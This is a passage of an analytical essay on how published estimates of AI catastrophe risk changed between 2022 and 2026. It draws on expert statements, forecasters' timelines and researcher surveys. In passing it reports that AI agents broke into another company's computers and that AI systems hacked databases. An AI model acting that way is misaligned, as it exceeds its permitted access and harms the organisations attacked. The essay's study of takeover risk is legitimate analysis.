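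Optimism of that kind lowers the 40%, not *p*. If Bengio now thought human-level AI was 95% likely by 2033 but put the risk if it arrived at only 21%, his overall estimate would again be about 20%. An unchanged answer from him could therefore hide two large changes of opinion that cancelled out. Companies also might not adopt a technical solution even if one were found. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that he and Hinton signed with about 400 scientists in October 2026. The letter asks for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and to record containment failures. Signing it suggests that Bengio doesn't think the problem is solved, but a person could sign it whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%.

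### Did Dario Amodei go up to 25%?

On a podcast in the autumn of 2023, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%. He counted misuse and conflict between countries as well as AI that escapes control. In February 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) described the same range as the chance that AI "could destroy humanity", a narrower and worse outcome. In September 2025, Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

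Amodei's 25% was already the top of his 2023 range, and he may have rounded to it because a single number is easier to say. It is 7.5 points above the middle of that range, 17.5%, but the outcome he was estimating also became vaguer. "Really, really badly" could cover disasters that fall short of what he described in 2023, and a broader outcome should get a higher probability even from someone whose opinions haven't changed. He doesn't appear to have said that he was revising his estimate.

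Journalists still treat the two versions as interchangeable. On 9 September 2026, Axios published two articles that cite the estimate by Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives it as 25%, while Scribner gives it as 10–25%. A reader who remembered the range from 2023 and saw only the first article might well conclude that Amodei had become more pessimistic.

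At a conference in March 2024, Elon Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. Hinton later told an interviewer, in a remark quoted by Fortune, that he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Musk on 10–20% for a takeover. Because each man was partly endorsing the other's number, the two estimates together deserve less weight than two made separately. Musk spoke of a 20% chance of annihilation on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, and Scribner still listed him at around 20% in September 2026. Much like Amodei, he was at the top of his earlier range, and there is no sign that he had reconsidered.

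### Figures without a partner

The remaining five people each have a figure on one side of o1 but nothing reliable to set against it on the other.

Paul Christiano's estimates from April 2023 would have been the most useful to see repeated, because he defined them carefully. Besides the 50% for a ruined future and 20% for extinction, he gave about 20% for an AI takeover, and the outcomes partly overlap. All three estimates are conditional on somebody building powerful AI, and they cover the ten years after that. If o1 convinced Christiano that powerful AI would come in 2030 instead of 2040, those ten years would start a decade earlier, but his probabilities could stay the same.

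They would change only if he also revised his view of how dangerous powerful AI would be. Christiano went on to lead research at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and he doesn't seem to have given a comparable public update.

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. In December 2023 his estimate was above 80%, up from about 20% two years before. This rise of roughly 60 points is one of the clearest and largest by any prominent researcher, and it happened entirely before reasoning models. Some of the people who became most alarmed in that period could not raise their estimates by as much again, because an estimate above 80%, like Hendrycks's, can rise by fewer than 20 points.

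In April 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist whose Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, posted an estimate of more than 90% for the probability that a race to AGI ends in humans losing control of the Earth. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who had considered the risk that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. The estimate assumes that the race happens, so it may not mean that Tegmark had become much more alarmed overall. Someone who gave it could have a much lower overall p(doom) if they thought governments would probably stop the race, and much of Tegmark's public work is aimed at preventing one.

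Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who worked on safety at OpenAI, put the risk at 5–50% in October 2026. In a blog post of March 2023, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he had given 2% as the chance of destroying the world that he might be willing to accept in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. Because the 2% was not an estimate of the risk, comparing the two figures doesn't show whether his estimate rose.

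His later range is also unusually broad, because it depends on the definition of doom and includes all kinds of ways humans might doom themselves with AI as a partial cause. A nuclear war started by a faulty AI warning system would presumably count, whereas most people who state a p(doom) mean something closer to AI taking over. The title of the 2023 post and the top of the 2026 range suggest that he has become more worried, but it isn't possible to say by how many points.

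Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of 12% in an August 2025 interview. Lists of p(doom)s credit him with an earlier figure of about 10%. If that figure is accurate and he meant the same thing by it, his estimate has risen by about two points, which is small enough that it might just be day-to-day variation.

Six of the nine comparisons are missing, so there could easily have been rises that nobody recorded. People who are becoming more worried might also be more likely to say so than people whose views are steady. If so, the lack of announcements is mild evidence against large increases. That inference is weak for executives, who have commercial reasons to be careful about what they say.

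### Who was speaking for the first time?

Expert alarm seemed to rise suddenly in September 2026, and much of the public debate began at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned on 8 September and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was right and put his own probability of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

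Hubinger's number was new to most readers, but he had been writing since 2019 about how a trained model might acquire goals of its own and hide them from its developers. Axios pointed out that better-known people had also been expressing similar views for years. Hubinger seems to have given no earlier figure for the same outcome and deadline, so he can't be counted as someone who raised his estimate.

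Geoffrey Irving is a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute. In October 2026 he gave a 50% chance of doom if somebody creates superintelligence, and said the figure reflected his personal uncertainty. He has worked on AI safety for many years, but he doesn't appear to have given a comparable estimate in 2023.

One person could consistently hold both the 50% estimate and Hubinger's "more than 10%", even though 50% sounds far more pessimistic. Someone who sees a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives early enough to do its damage before the autumn of 2036, and a 50% chance that it kills everyone if it does, would put the chance of extinction by then at 15%.

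New speakers can raise the average of public risk estimates even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical group of 20 researchers whose opinions stay fixed from 2023 to 2026, the ten who talk to reporters in 2023 average 15%, and the ten who keep quiet average 35%. By 2026 five of the quiet ones, also averaging 35%, have begun to talk. The average published figure rises from 15% to about 22%, and a reader who didn't keep track of names would think that experts had grown more pessimistic.

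Many insiders had probably become more willing to speak publicly about the risk. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully for the press to sound reasonable, but that he heard the same people express fear in private. He had just resigned in protest, so he isn't a neutral witness. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* mentions a July 2026 open letter in which employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some co-founders, urged the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. People who had feared for their jobs or reputations if they named a probability had less reason to hold back once so many colleagues had signed such a letter.

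New speakers can also lower the average estimate. Hubinger's stated minimum was no higher than the bottom of the ranges Hinton and Amodei had been giving for two years or more, so adding it to a list of older figures might lower the average, though the comparison is poor because his estimate covered a shorter period. The biggest change was that the figure came from an employee with day-to-day responsibility for alignment, shortly after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers and a few weeks before Anthropic was expected to sell shares to the public. Some people thought his post was a blunder and others thought it was a calculated attempt to advertise the power of Anthropic's products, but neither interpretation shows whether he had revised his estimate.

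### One number, many headlines

As Hubinger's estimate spread, it also came to look like several separate ones. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) attributed his figure of more than 10% to Coxon, and Hinton then agreed on television that about 10% was reasonable. Articles that week also cited Hinton's usual range, Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25%. A reader could easily have come across five or six estimates in two days, although only Hubinger had volunteered a new one.

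The Los Angeles Times summary also shortened Hubinger's deadline for AI wiping out humanity. The article itself correctly gives the deadline as "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036, but the summary says "this decade". If the risk is spread evenly over time, fitting the same 10% into the three and a third years left before 2030 roughly triples the risk in each year. Someone who read only the summary would therefore think Hubinger was much more pessimistic than he was in his post.

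An online list of p(doom)s gives a range of 5–50% for Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, with the date May 2025. That is only the date when somebody looked the range up. Legg gave it in a written question-and-answer session in 2011, 11 years before ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence of what he thought after o1.

Even when speakers repeat a figure themselves, it may not be a fresh estimate. "I often say 10 to 20%", Hinton told the podcaster Steven Bartlett, in a transcript published by The Singju Post, and added that this was just his gut. After a few dozen interviews, a person may answer from memory. They also have a reason to keep the same answer, since they would have to explain a new one.

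Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that Hinton's 10–20% estimate was not based on science and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he hadn't been predicting anything specific. According to Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026), he said he gave numbers to tell people the risk was serious, though nobody knew how serious. He compared the risk to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board.

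A number chosen to warn people needn't change when the evidence does. Ten percent is enough to alarm them, and 30% would add little to the message while inviting more arguments about where it came from. The economist Tim Harford observed that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy, including conversation, attention and reputation, and wondered whether exchanging p(doom)s was a good way to start a serious discussion of AI or a good way to avoid one. His doubt is fair, but it is a stronger objection to using the numbers to measure small changes than to the warning itself. Hinton's steady range is good evidence that he still considers the danger serious, but it is weak evidence that reasoning models didn't change his opinion of it.

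Direct statements about change are more informative but rare. The developer of the speech generator 15.ai, known as 15, wrote in September 2026 that an impressive AI proof in mathematics had hardly changed their p(doom) of less than 1%. Destiny, a political streamer, raised his to 5% in February 2026 at the end of a debate about it, so he may have been responding more to an argument than to any new system. Neither was among the scientists and executives who raised the alarm in 2023, but both said whether their estimates had changed, which almost none of the more famous people had done.

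## Did forecasters who changed their dates also change their risk figures?

Judging by their published figures, forecasters who changed their dates mostly did not change their risk estimates. Several well-known forecasters moved their dates for very capable AI later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. If their risk figures depended heavily on the dates, the figures should have fallen and then risen, but none of these forecasters seems to have published a new risk figure with either change. The clearest revision by any of them was a fall in Daniel Kokotajlo's p(doom) in 2023, which had nothing to do with dates.

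People who publish both a timeline and a p(doom) provide the closest test of whether one affects the other, but they are a small, self-selected group. Three of the four in the table wrote *AI 2027* together, so their views aren't independent. The dates are medians, except for Ryan Greenblatt's.

| Forecaster | Dates | Risk figures |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI can do all of an AI company's coding: late 2029, then mid-2028 (April 2026) | 85%, then 70% (spring 2023); 70–80% (April 2025) |
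| Eli Lifland | Same milestone: early 2032, then mid-2030 (April 2026) | About 50% (2022) |
| Scott Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs: 2034 (2026), views unchanged since *AI 2027* | 20%, unchanged |
| Ryan Greenblatt | AI research fully automated by the end of 2028: 25%, then 15% (2025), then just under 30% (2026) | None given with either change |

Zvi Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith have all written about AI timelines and risk, but comparable estimates of both from before and after o1 don't seem to be available for any of them.

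### Why Kokotajlo became less pessimistic in 2023

In spring 2023, a reader who remembered Kokotajlo's p(doom) as 85% asked him why it had dropped to 70%. Kokotajlo replied that he had thought through his timelines extremely well but was much less certain of his p(doom), which was also less stable.

His reasons were mostly about how people had reacted. Hinton and Bengio had said publicly that they were worried. The open letter calling for a pause and Eliezer Yudkowsky's podcast appearances had been received better than he expected. The big AI companies, especially OpenAI, where he then worked, kept saying that superintelligence might come soon, might kill everyone and needed regulation. He also saw some encouraging progress in alignment research and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

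He thought the news about AI capabilities was bad, but he had expected it. Hobbyists were experimenting with AutoGPT, an early program for turning language models into agents, and Google DeepMind seemed to be starting an enormous AGI project. He had always assumed that other large companies would eventually start racing. Progress so far also matched a scenario he had written in which AI took over in 2027.

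Kokotajlo lowered his probability of doom from 85% to 70%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.41. Ben, who started at 20%, would fall to about 9% if he gave the same news as much weight. Kokotajlo no longer expected the companies to deny all danger and the government to believe them until it was too late. He still thought that in the most likely bad future, governments would pass rules that failed to gain significant time.

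Another reader agreed that events had gone better than expected, but had become more pessimistic because two especially good futures now looked much less likely. Much of this reader's hope had rested on AI stopping before it reached human level or on humanity handling the risk unusually well. Kokotajlo answered that he had basically written off both possibilities by 2021.

People like Kokotajlo, who already expected rapid progress, had little doubt that AGI would arrive, so GPT-4 could hardly raise their risk estimates by making AGI seem more likely.

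Carlsmith argues that people who think doom is unlikely should generally expect to become less worried as evidence comes in, so it's a red flag if they grow steadily more worried. He makes an exception for people who see a small risk that depends on something likely but not certain, such as AGI arriving by a given date. Someone who thinks AGI is 80% likely by 2040, and that it would carry a 10% risk of doom, puts the total risk at 8%. They have an 80% chance of learning that AGI is coming, which would raise their estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance of learning that it isn't, which would lower it to zero. The average is still 8%, but most people in this position will become somewhat more worried before they find out whether AGI is safe. If they were already 95% sure of AGI, their estimate would rise only from 9.5% to 10%.

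### Other people whose estimates fell

Kokotajlo wasn't the only one to find the public reaction to GPT-4 reassuring. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread at the end of 2023 about how the year in AI had changed readers' views, one person said their p(doom) had gone down because politicians and the public were now willing to discuss the danger. They called the change moderate, not massive, because their timelines had also become shorter.

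Another respondent, who was about to join the British government's AI safety institute, lowered their risk estimate from around 30% to around 25%, though their timelines hadn't changed. The only new ability of GPT-4 that had really surprised them was handling more than one kind of input, but they hadn't predicted that the model would make governments take AI seriously. They had also become less worried about misaligned AI over the next five years and more worried about people misusing it, because language models didn't seem to pursue goals of their own by default.

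These are only two people, but estimates seem to have moved both ways elsewhere. In his newsletter *AI #45*, Zvi Mowshowitz observed that as many p(doom) estimates went up in 2023 as went down. Estimates did rise that year among many scientists and executives who had previously paid little attention to the danger. People who had worried about it for years were more likely to have expected the technical progress and to find the public response better than they had feared.

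One critic argued that people with high p(doom)s had been far too pessimistic about governments before ChatGPT, and should have corrected more once they saw their mistake. Someone replied that governments might still intervene in ways that made things worse. Anyone whose risk estimate fell in 2023 because they expected good regulation would have reason to raise it again if the regulation never came, even if their timeline stayed the same.

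### The changing dates of 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo moved his dates later in the months after he published *AI 2027*. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, he argued that AGI could arrive by 2029. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he now expected AI to code autonomously, and so speed up its own development, later than he had previously predicted.

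That headline could lead readers to confuse a later date with a lower risk. A later date reduces the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, but Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance that one ever happens might hardly have changed.

The dates soon moved earlier again. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Halstead published a new forecast of when AI could do all of an AI company's coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November Lifland feared that people might lose control of their future within 3 to 12 months. This statement gives a time frame but no probability.

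Neither man seems to have published a new p(doom) with any of these changes. Kokotajlo gave his 70–80% estimate in April 2025, before his timeline lengthened and then shortened. He had given 70% in spring 2023, and although o1 came out between the two estimates, the figure rose by at most ten points and perhaps not at all.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's answers to Lifland's 2022 poll suggest that earlier dates should have raised their risk figures only slightly. Kokotajlo had put the risk at 90% if AGI arrived before 2030 and 75% if it arrived in the 2030s. If the April 2026 forecast moved 15 percentage points of probability from the later period to the earlier one, his total risk should rise by 15% of that 15-point difference, or a little over two points. Lifland's two estimates were only five points apart, so the same shift should raise his total by less than one point.

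Changes that small would not show up in a range as wide as 70–80%, particularly for someone who already considered his p(doom) unstable. The lack of new figures in 2025 and 2026 is therefore roughly what we should expect if their conditional risks stayed the same. It doesn't prove that they did, because either man could have changed his mind about the danger itself without publishing a number.

Lifland's timeline has moved much further since 2022, when his weights put the median for AGI around 2050. If he now expects AGI soon after AI can do all the coding, his timeline is close to the hypothetical one in the earlier calculation, which raised his total risk estimate from about 50% to 56%. Shorter timelines alone wouldn't explain a much larger rise. But he doesn't seem to have given a later figure for the same question, so we can't check how much his estimate has changed.

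### Two forecasters who kept the subjects apart

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He wrote that he hadn't changed his mind since *AI 2027*, because his timeline had always been somewhat longer than that of the group's median member. He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on dates, but prefers Lifland's later ones to Kokotajlo's.

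Alexander's 20% is the chance that the first AIs too powerful for people to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that they or the people who control them permanently curtail human potential in some other way, or that a war or engineered pandemic does so first. His total for a permanent catastrophe is therefore 20% + 80% × 30%, or 44%. Comparing his 20% with Kokotajlo's 70–80% could easily exaggerate their disagreement.

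He kept his estimate at 20%, although he had given that number before he considered a pause in AI development realistic. He now sees a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause. If such a pause removed all the danger, his estimate should fall to 12%. He thinks the reduction would be smaller, because pauses are more likely in futures that were already fairly safe and because a pause might mostly delay the danger. He suspects his true figures with and without the possibility of a pause lie a few points on either side of 20%, and he rounds both to 20% partly because people object to overly precise estimates. He says he may also be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

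Alexander thinks time matters, but a small change in his timeline probably wouldn't show up in his p(doom). He estimates that p(doom) would be 20 points lower with a very good alignment team that had plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre, rushed one. If AGI arrived a year or two earlier, his p(doom) would presumably rise by only part of those 20 points, since the estimate also covers the quality of the team and its resources.

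Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, changed his dates in 2025 without publishing a change in his risk estimate. At the start of the year he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. Later that year, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

Greenblatt lengthened his timeline after seeing reasoning models improve. He had thought that much more reinforcement learning might push METR's time horizon to eight hours by then. Instead, the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically, and much of the gain may have come from a single jump when OpenAI released o3. Progress was fast, but slower than he had thought it might be. A newcomer could have looked at the same chart and concluded that AGI was much closer than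 they had thought.

Redwood Research reported that in 2026 Greenblatt raised his probability for the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, slightly above where he had started. He warned that his guesses were likely to change when he thought about them again. Based on his answers to Lifland's poll, moving 15 points of probability to the years before 2030 would add about two points to his total if they came from the 2030s, and about four if they came from after 2060. His biggest stated disagreements with Kokotajlo in 2025 were also about dates, namely whether time horizons would soon start growing faster and how long it would take to get from month-long tasks to fully automated research engineering.

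### From 3% to 17% in eleven claims

Liam Robins, a blogger, is one of the few people who have explained a change in their p(doom) in enough detail for others to check it. His estimate rose from 3.38% in June 2025 to 17.42% in 2026 (*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*). Both times he used the "Doom Train", a list by the podcaster Liron Shapira of eleven claims that contradict the case for doom. In Shapira's view, anyone who isn't worried about AI must accept at least one of them. Robins gave each claim a probability, except the last, which he considered impossible to quantify. He merged the fifth and sixth into one question about whether people could stop a misaligned AGI.

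| Claim | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon (by 2040) | 15% | 5% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| 4. Intelligence makes AI morally good | 30% | 15% |
| 5–6. People will identify and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 30% |
| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% | 25% |
| 8. People can align superintelligence | 20% | 20% |
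| 9. If they do, peace will follow | 80% | 80% |
| 10. A misaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% |
| 11. Worrying about AI doom is bad reasoning | No figure | No figure |

Robins combines these numbers in a flowchart, which produces his 2026 result as follows. The most dangerous case is an AI that tries to take over. He gives an 80% chance that attempts to align it fail, a 70% chance that people then fail to stop it, and a 99% chance that it then doesn't spare them, which multiply to 55.4%. If alignment works, there is still a 20% chance that things end badly, which adds four points. The same 20% applies if AI turns out to be good, physically harmless or uninterested in conquest. Averaging all these cases gives a 44.9% risk if AI far beyond human intelligence is possible and AGI arrives by 2040. Robins thinks there is a 94% chance of both, so the total risk is 42.2%.

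The same calculation with his 2025 numbers gives 44.6% × 84%, or 37.5%. His conditional risk had hardly changed, so almost all of the 4.7-point rise came from the change in his date.

But his conditional risk stayed level only because two changes of opinion nearly cancelled out. Robins had become more doubtful that intelligence makes AI good, partly because AI systems had hacked into databases and then admitted that this was wrong. Alone, this would have raised his total by 4.4 points, as much as the earlier date did. He had also become more hopeful that people would stop a misaligned AGI, because companies and officials were responding to that year's incidents. This would have lowered his total by about 3.5 points. AI agents contributed to both changes and also helped persuade him that AGI was close.

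Most of the rise in his headline figure came instead from a change in how he adjusted his own estimate. In 2025 Robins thought 37.5% seemed far too high, so he multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials didn't seem to be either. The result was 3.38%. In 2026 he dropped the first and third adjustments and replaced the second with a weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to the median superforecaster's 0.88% and 40% to his own 42.22%. The result was 17.42%.

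| Change | P(doom) afterwards | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure, June 2025 | 3.4% | |
| New weight for other people's opinions | 15.5% | 12.2 |
| AGI more likely by 2040 | 17.3% | 1.8 |
| Claims 4 and 5–6 | 17.4% | 0.1 |

Robins's new date accounts for about an eighth of the 14-point increase in his risk estimate. That share depends on the order in which his changes are applied, and the new date would have added only 0.4 points if he had kept his old adjustments. He acknowledges that most of the increase came from changing his method.

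The method also has problems. In 2025 Robins multiplied probabilities by three numbers he called Bayes factors, but Bayes factors should multiply odds, and using them correctly would have given about 5.1%. In 2026 he averaged percentages, with weights of 60% and 40%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights would have given 4.9%, so he might have reported no increase. The superforecasters' 0.88% is also for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which isn't the outcome Robins was estimating, though he points out that their threshold is easier to reach.

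Robins had also changed his mind somewhat before the events of 2026. According to the notes for a podcast debate between the two men, hosted by Shapira, he went from 3% to 8% during it. That five-point rise came from listening to someone argue, and his estimate later rose by about nine more points.

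## Did the typical expert's estimate rise between 2022 and 2026?

The typical expert's estimate had probably risen a little by the end of 2024, but there is no good evidence on whether it has changed in the two years since. The longest-running survey of AI researchers found no increase in 2023, when many well-known people were warning about AI risk. Its median answer doubled in the next round, but respondents' opinions overall had changed much less. Other organisations have surveyed experts since then, but they asked different people different questions.

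### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. It invites people who recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, so most respondents are working researchers who aren't known for their views on risk. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

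The survey's respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is stricter than most definitions of AGI. The main risk question is about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It has no deadline and doesn't assume that anyone builds such machines.

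| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people answered | Summer 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every job | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Extinction or disempowerment, median | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |

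The first two columns come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts originally reported 2059 for the 2022 round and later recalculated it as 2060. The 2024 answers come from a 2026 article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*. SMARTmania's Czech article, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports the same median and a mean of 18%.

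Neither row of dates deserves much trust as a forecast. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet researchers expected the jobs to take between 56 and 104 years longer. The dates also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023 AI Impacts gave half the respondents a set of years and asked for probabilities, and their answers put the 50% date 34 years away. It gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked for years, and their answers put it 17 years away. Producing a single date also requires fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves, and Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

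Comparisons between rounds are safer, because the 2023 questions were nearly identical to those of 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Researchers did bring their dates forward in 2023. Even the question format that produced later dates gave 34 years that year, less than the 37 years from the two formats combined in 2022. AI Impacts widened its invitations from two conferences to six venues in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

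### Earlier dates, same risk

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In those 14 months, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The median risk estimate stayed at 5%. The mean rose by half a point, which is too small to show a real change because only 149 people answered this question in 2022 and the sampling error on the difference is about two points.

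Other respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people couldn't control advanced AI. Their median was 10% in both years, and the mean fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. This is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so these estimates should have been lower than those for the main question. They were higher, apparently because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

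For a third question, everyone assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Their answers are therefore conditional, like Ben's. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a 2016 median of 5% for "extremely bad" (the example given was human extinction), and the median was still 5% in 2022 and 2023. But the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of people giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, so by this measure researchers became slightly less worried in the year of the open letters.

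So the typical AI researcher's risk estimate doesn't seem to have risen in 2023. The rise was among people who chose to speak publicly, who were never a representative sample.

The earlier dates gave researchers little arithmetical reason to raise their answers. The main risk question has no deadline, so earlier arrival raises the answer only if it is more dangerous than later arrival. A rough interpolation from the 2022 answers gives a 37% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. In 2023 the figure was 50%, so about 13 points of probability had moved from after 2047 to before it. In Lifland's poll, Grace's own answers for early and late arrival were only eight points apart. For someone with her views, the shift adds at most 13% of that gap, or about one point, which most respondents would have rounded away.

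Researchers expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, but they didn't expect a faster takeoff once it arrived. A faster takeoff is one of the main reasons for thinking that early AI would be more dangerous. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median estimates were a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within those two years.

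### How a median can double

For the fourth round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses. It then removed those from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 responses. The respondents answered in December 2024, three months after o1, the first reasoning model, but before DeepSeek's R1, METR's time horizons and *AI 2027*. Agents that could do useful work barely existed at the time. The round can therefore reflect reactions to o1 and to the public debate of 2023 and 2024, but not to most of the systems that followed.

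The new median of 10% comes from answers given 19 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, when newspapers were full of stories about the break-in and resignations, so a reader who missed the survey date could easily mistake the median for a reaction to that summer's events.

The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in opinion, because people asked for a probability like this tend to give round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. If 48% of respondents give 10% or more, the median is likely to be 5%, but if 51% do, it rises to 10%.

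The share of respondents who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more rose by three to seven percentage points between 2023 and 2024. In 2023, AI Impacts used three versions of the extinction question: a general one, one about control, and one limited to the next 100 years. The share ranged from 41% to 51%, depending on the version. The 51% must belong to the control version, since it was the only one with a median of 10%. Weighting the versions by their number of respondents gives a combined share between 44% and 48%. In 2024, according to Portfolio, the share was 51% of 1,489 people.

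The combined means show a similar pattern, rising 1.6 points from 16.6% in 2023 to 18.2% in 2024. If answers were as spread out in 2024 as in 2023, that rise is about twice the standard error, so chance alone is a possible but unlikely explanation. The comparison also assumes that similar proportions of people received each version.

A change in who replied could explain some of the increase. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and in the 2023 round people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. If such people were more likely to reply in 2024, the average would rise without anyone changing their mind. The survey probably also has too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. These researchers see new systems first, but it isn't clear whether including more of them would raise or lower the risk estimates.

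Answers to other questions suggest that the mood hardly changed. The share of respondents who considered AI-generated false information a substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83%, and for large-scale manipulation of public opinion it fell from 79% to 77%. Support for more safety research rose from 70% to 72%. In both years about a third of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. But the share of the whole sample that chose *much* slower progress rose from 5% to 9%, so a minority had become considerably more worried, or at least more willing to say so.

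That may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The rise from a third to more than half may be partly due to the wording, because AI Impacts had asked about the speed of AI progress in general and offered faster progress as an option. Support for a slowdown also doesn't show how high someone thinks the risk is. Someone might support one at a risk of 2%, or oppose it at 20% because they expect other countries to carry on.

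### What a steady median can hide

A median can hide large changes as well as exaggerate small ones. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 40 put the risk at 1%, 20 put it at 5%, and 40 put it at 20%. Over the next year, a new model leads 15 of the optimists to raise their estimates to 20%, while new safety laws lead 15 of the pessimists to lower theirs to 1%. Thirty researchers have changed their estimates by 19 points, but the median is still 5% and the mean is also unchanged.

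Experts' estimates may have moved in opposite directions around 2023, when Hendrycks became far more pessimistic and Kokotajlo became less pessimistic. AI Impacts' survey can't show whether the same happened among ordinary researchers, because it draws a new sample each time and compares only the totals. Tracking individual changes would require surveying the same people again.

### A tournament in 2022 and a panel in 2026

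The Forecasting Research Institute asked different groups of experts about AI catastrophe before ChatGPT and after the arrival of agents. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, specialists in various dangers and superforecasters gave estimates, argued in teams and then revised them. Both the tournament and the institute's 2026 expert panel defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

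| Estimate | AI experts, 2022 tournament | Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Median expert, 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | No matching figure |

The experts appear to have become less worried. Even if certain of rapid progress, the median panel member would put the risk at only 10%, lower than the tournament's AI experts put it without assuming any scenario.

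The most likely explanation is that the tournament and the panel drew on different experts. The tournament recruited people who specialised in the risks of AI, and people choose that speciality partly because the risks worry them. The panel also includes economists, policy specialists and computer scientists who work on other things. The tournament's participants had also spent months discussing catastrophe, and its organisers rewarded them for persuasive arguments and for guessing well what others would say. The panel's members answer questions about catastrophe among many others on subjects such as employment and medicine. Any of these differences could move a median by several points.

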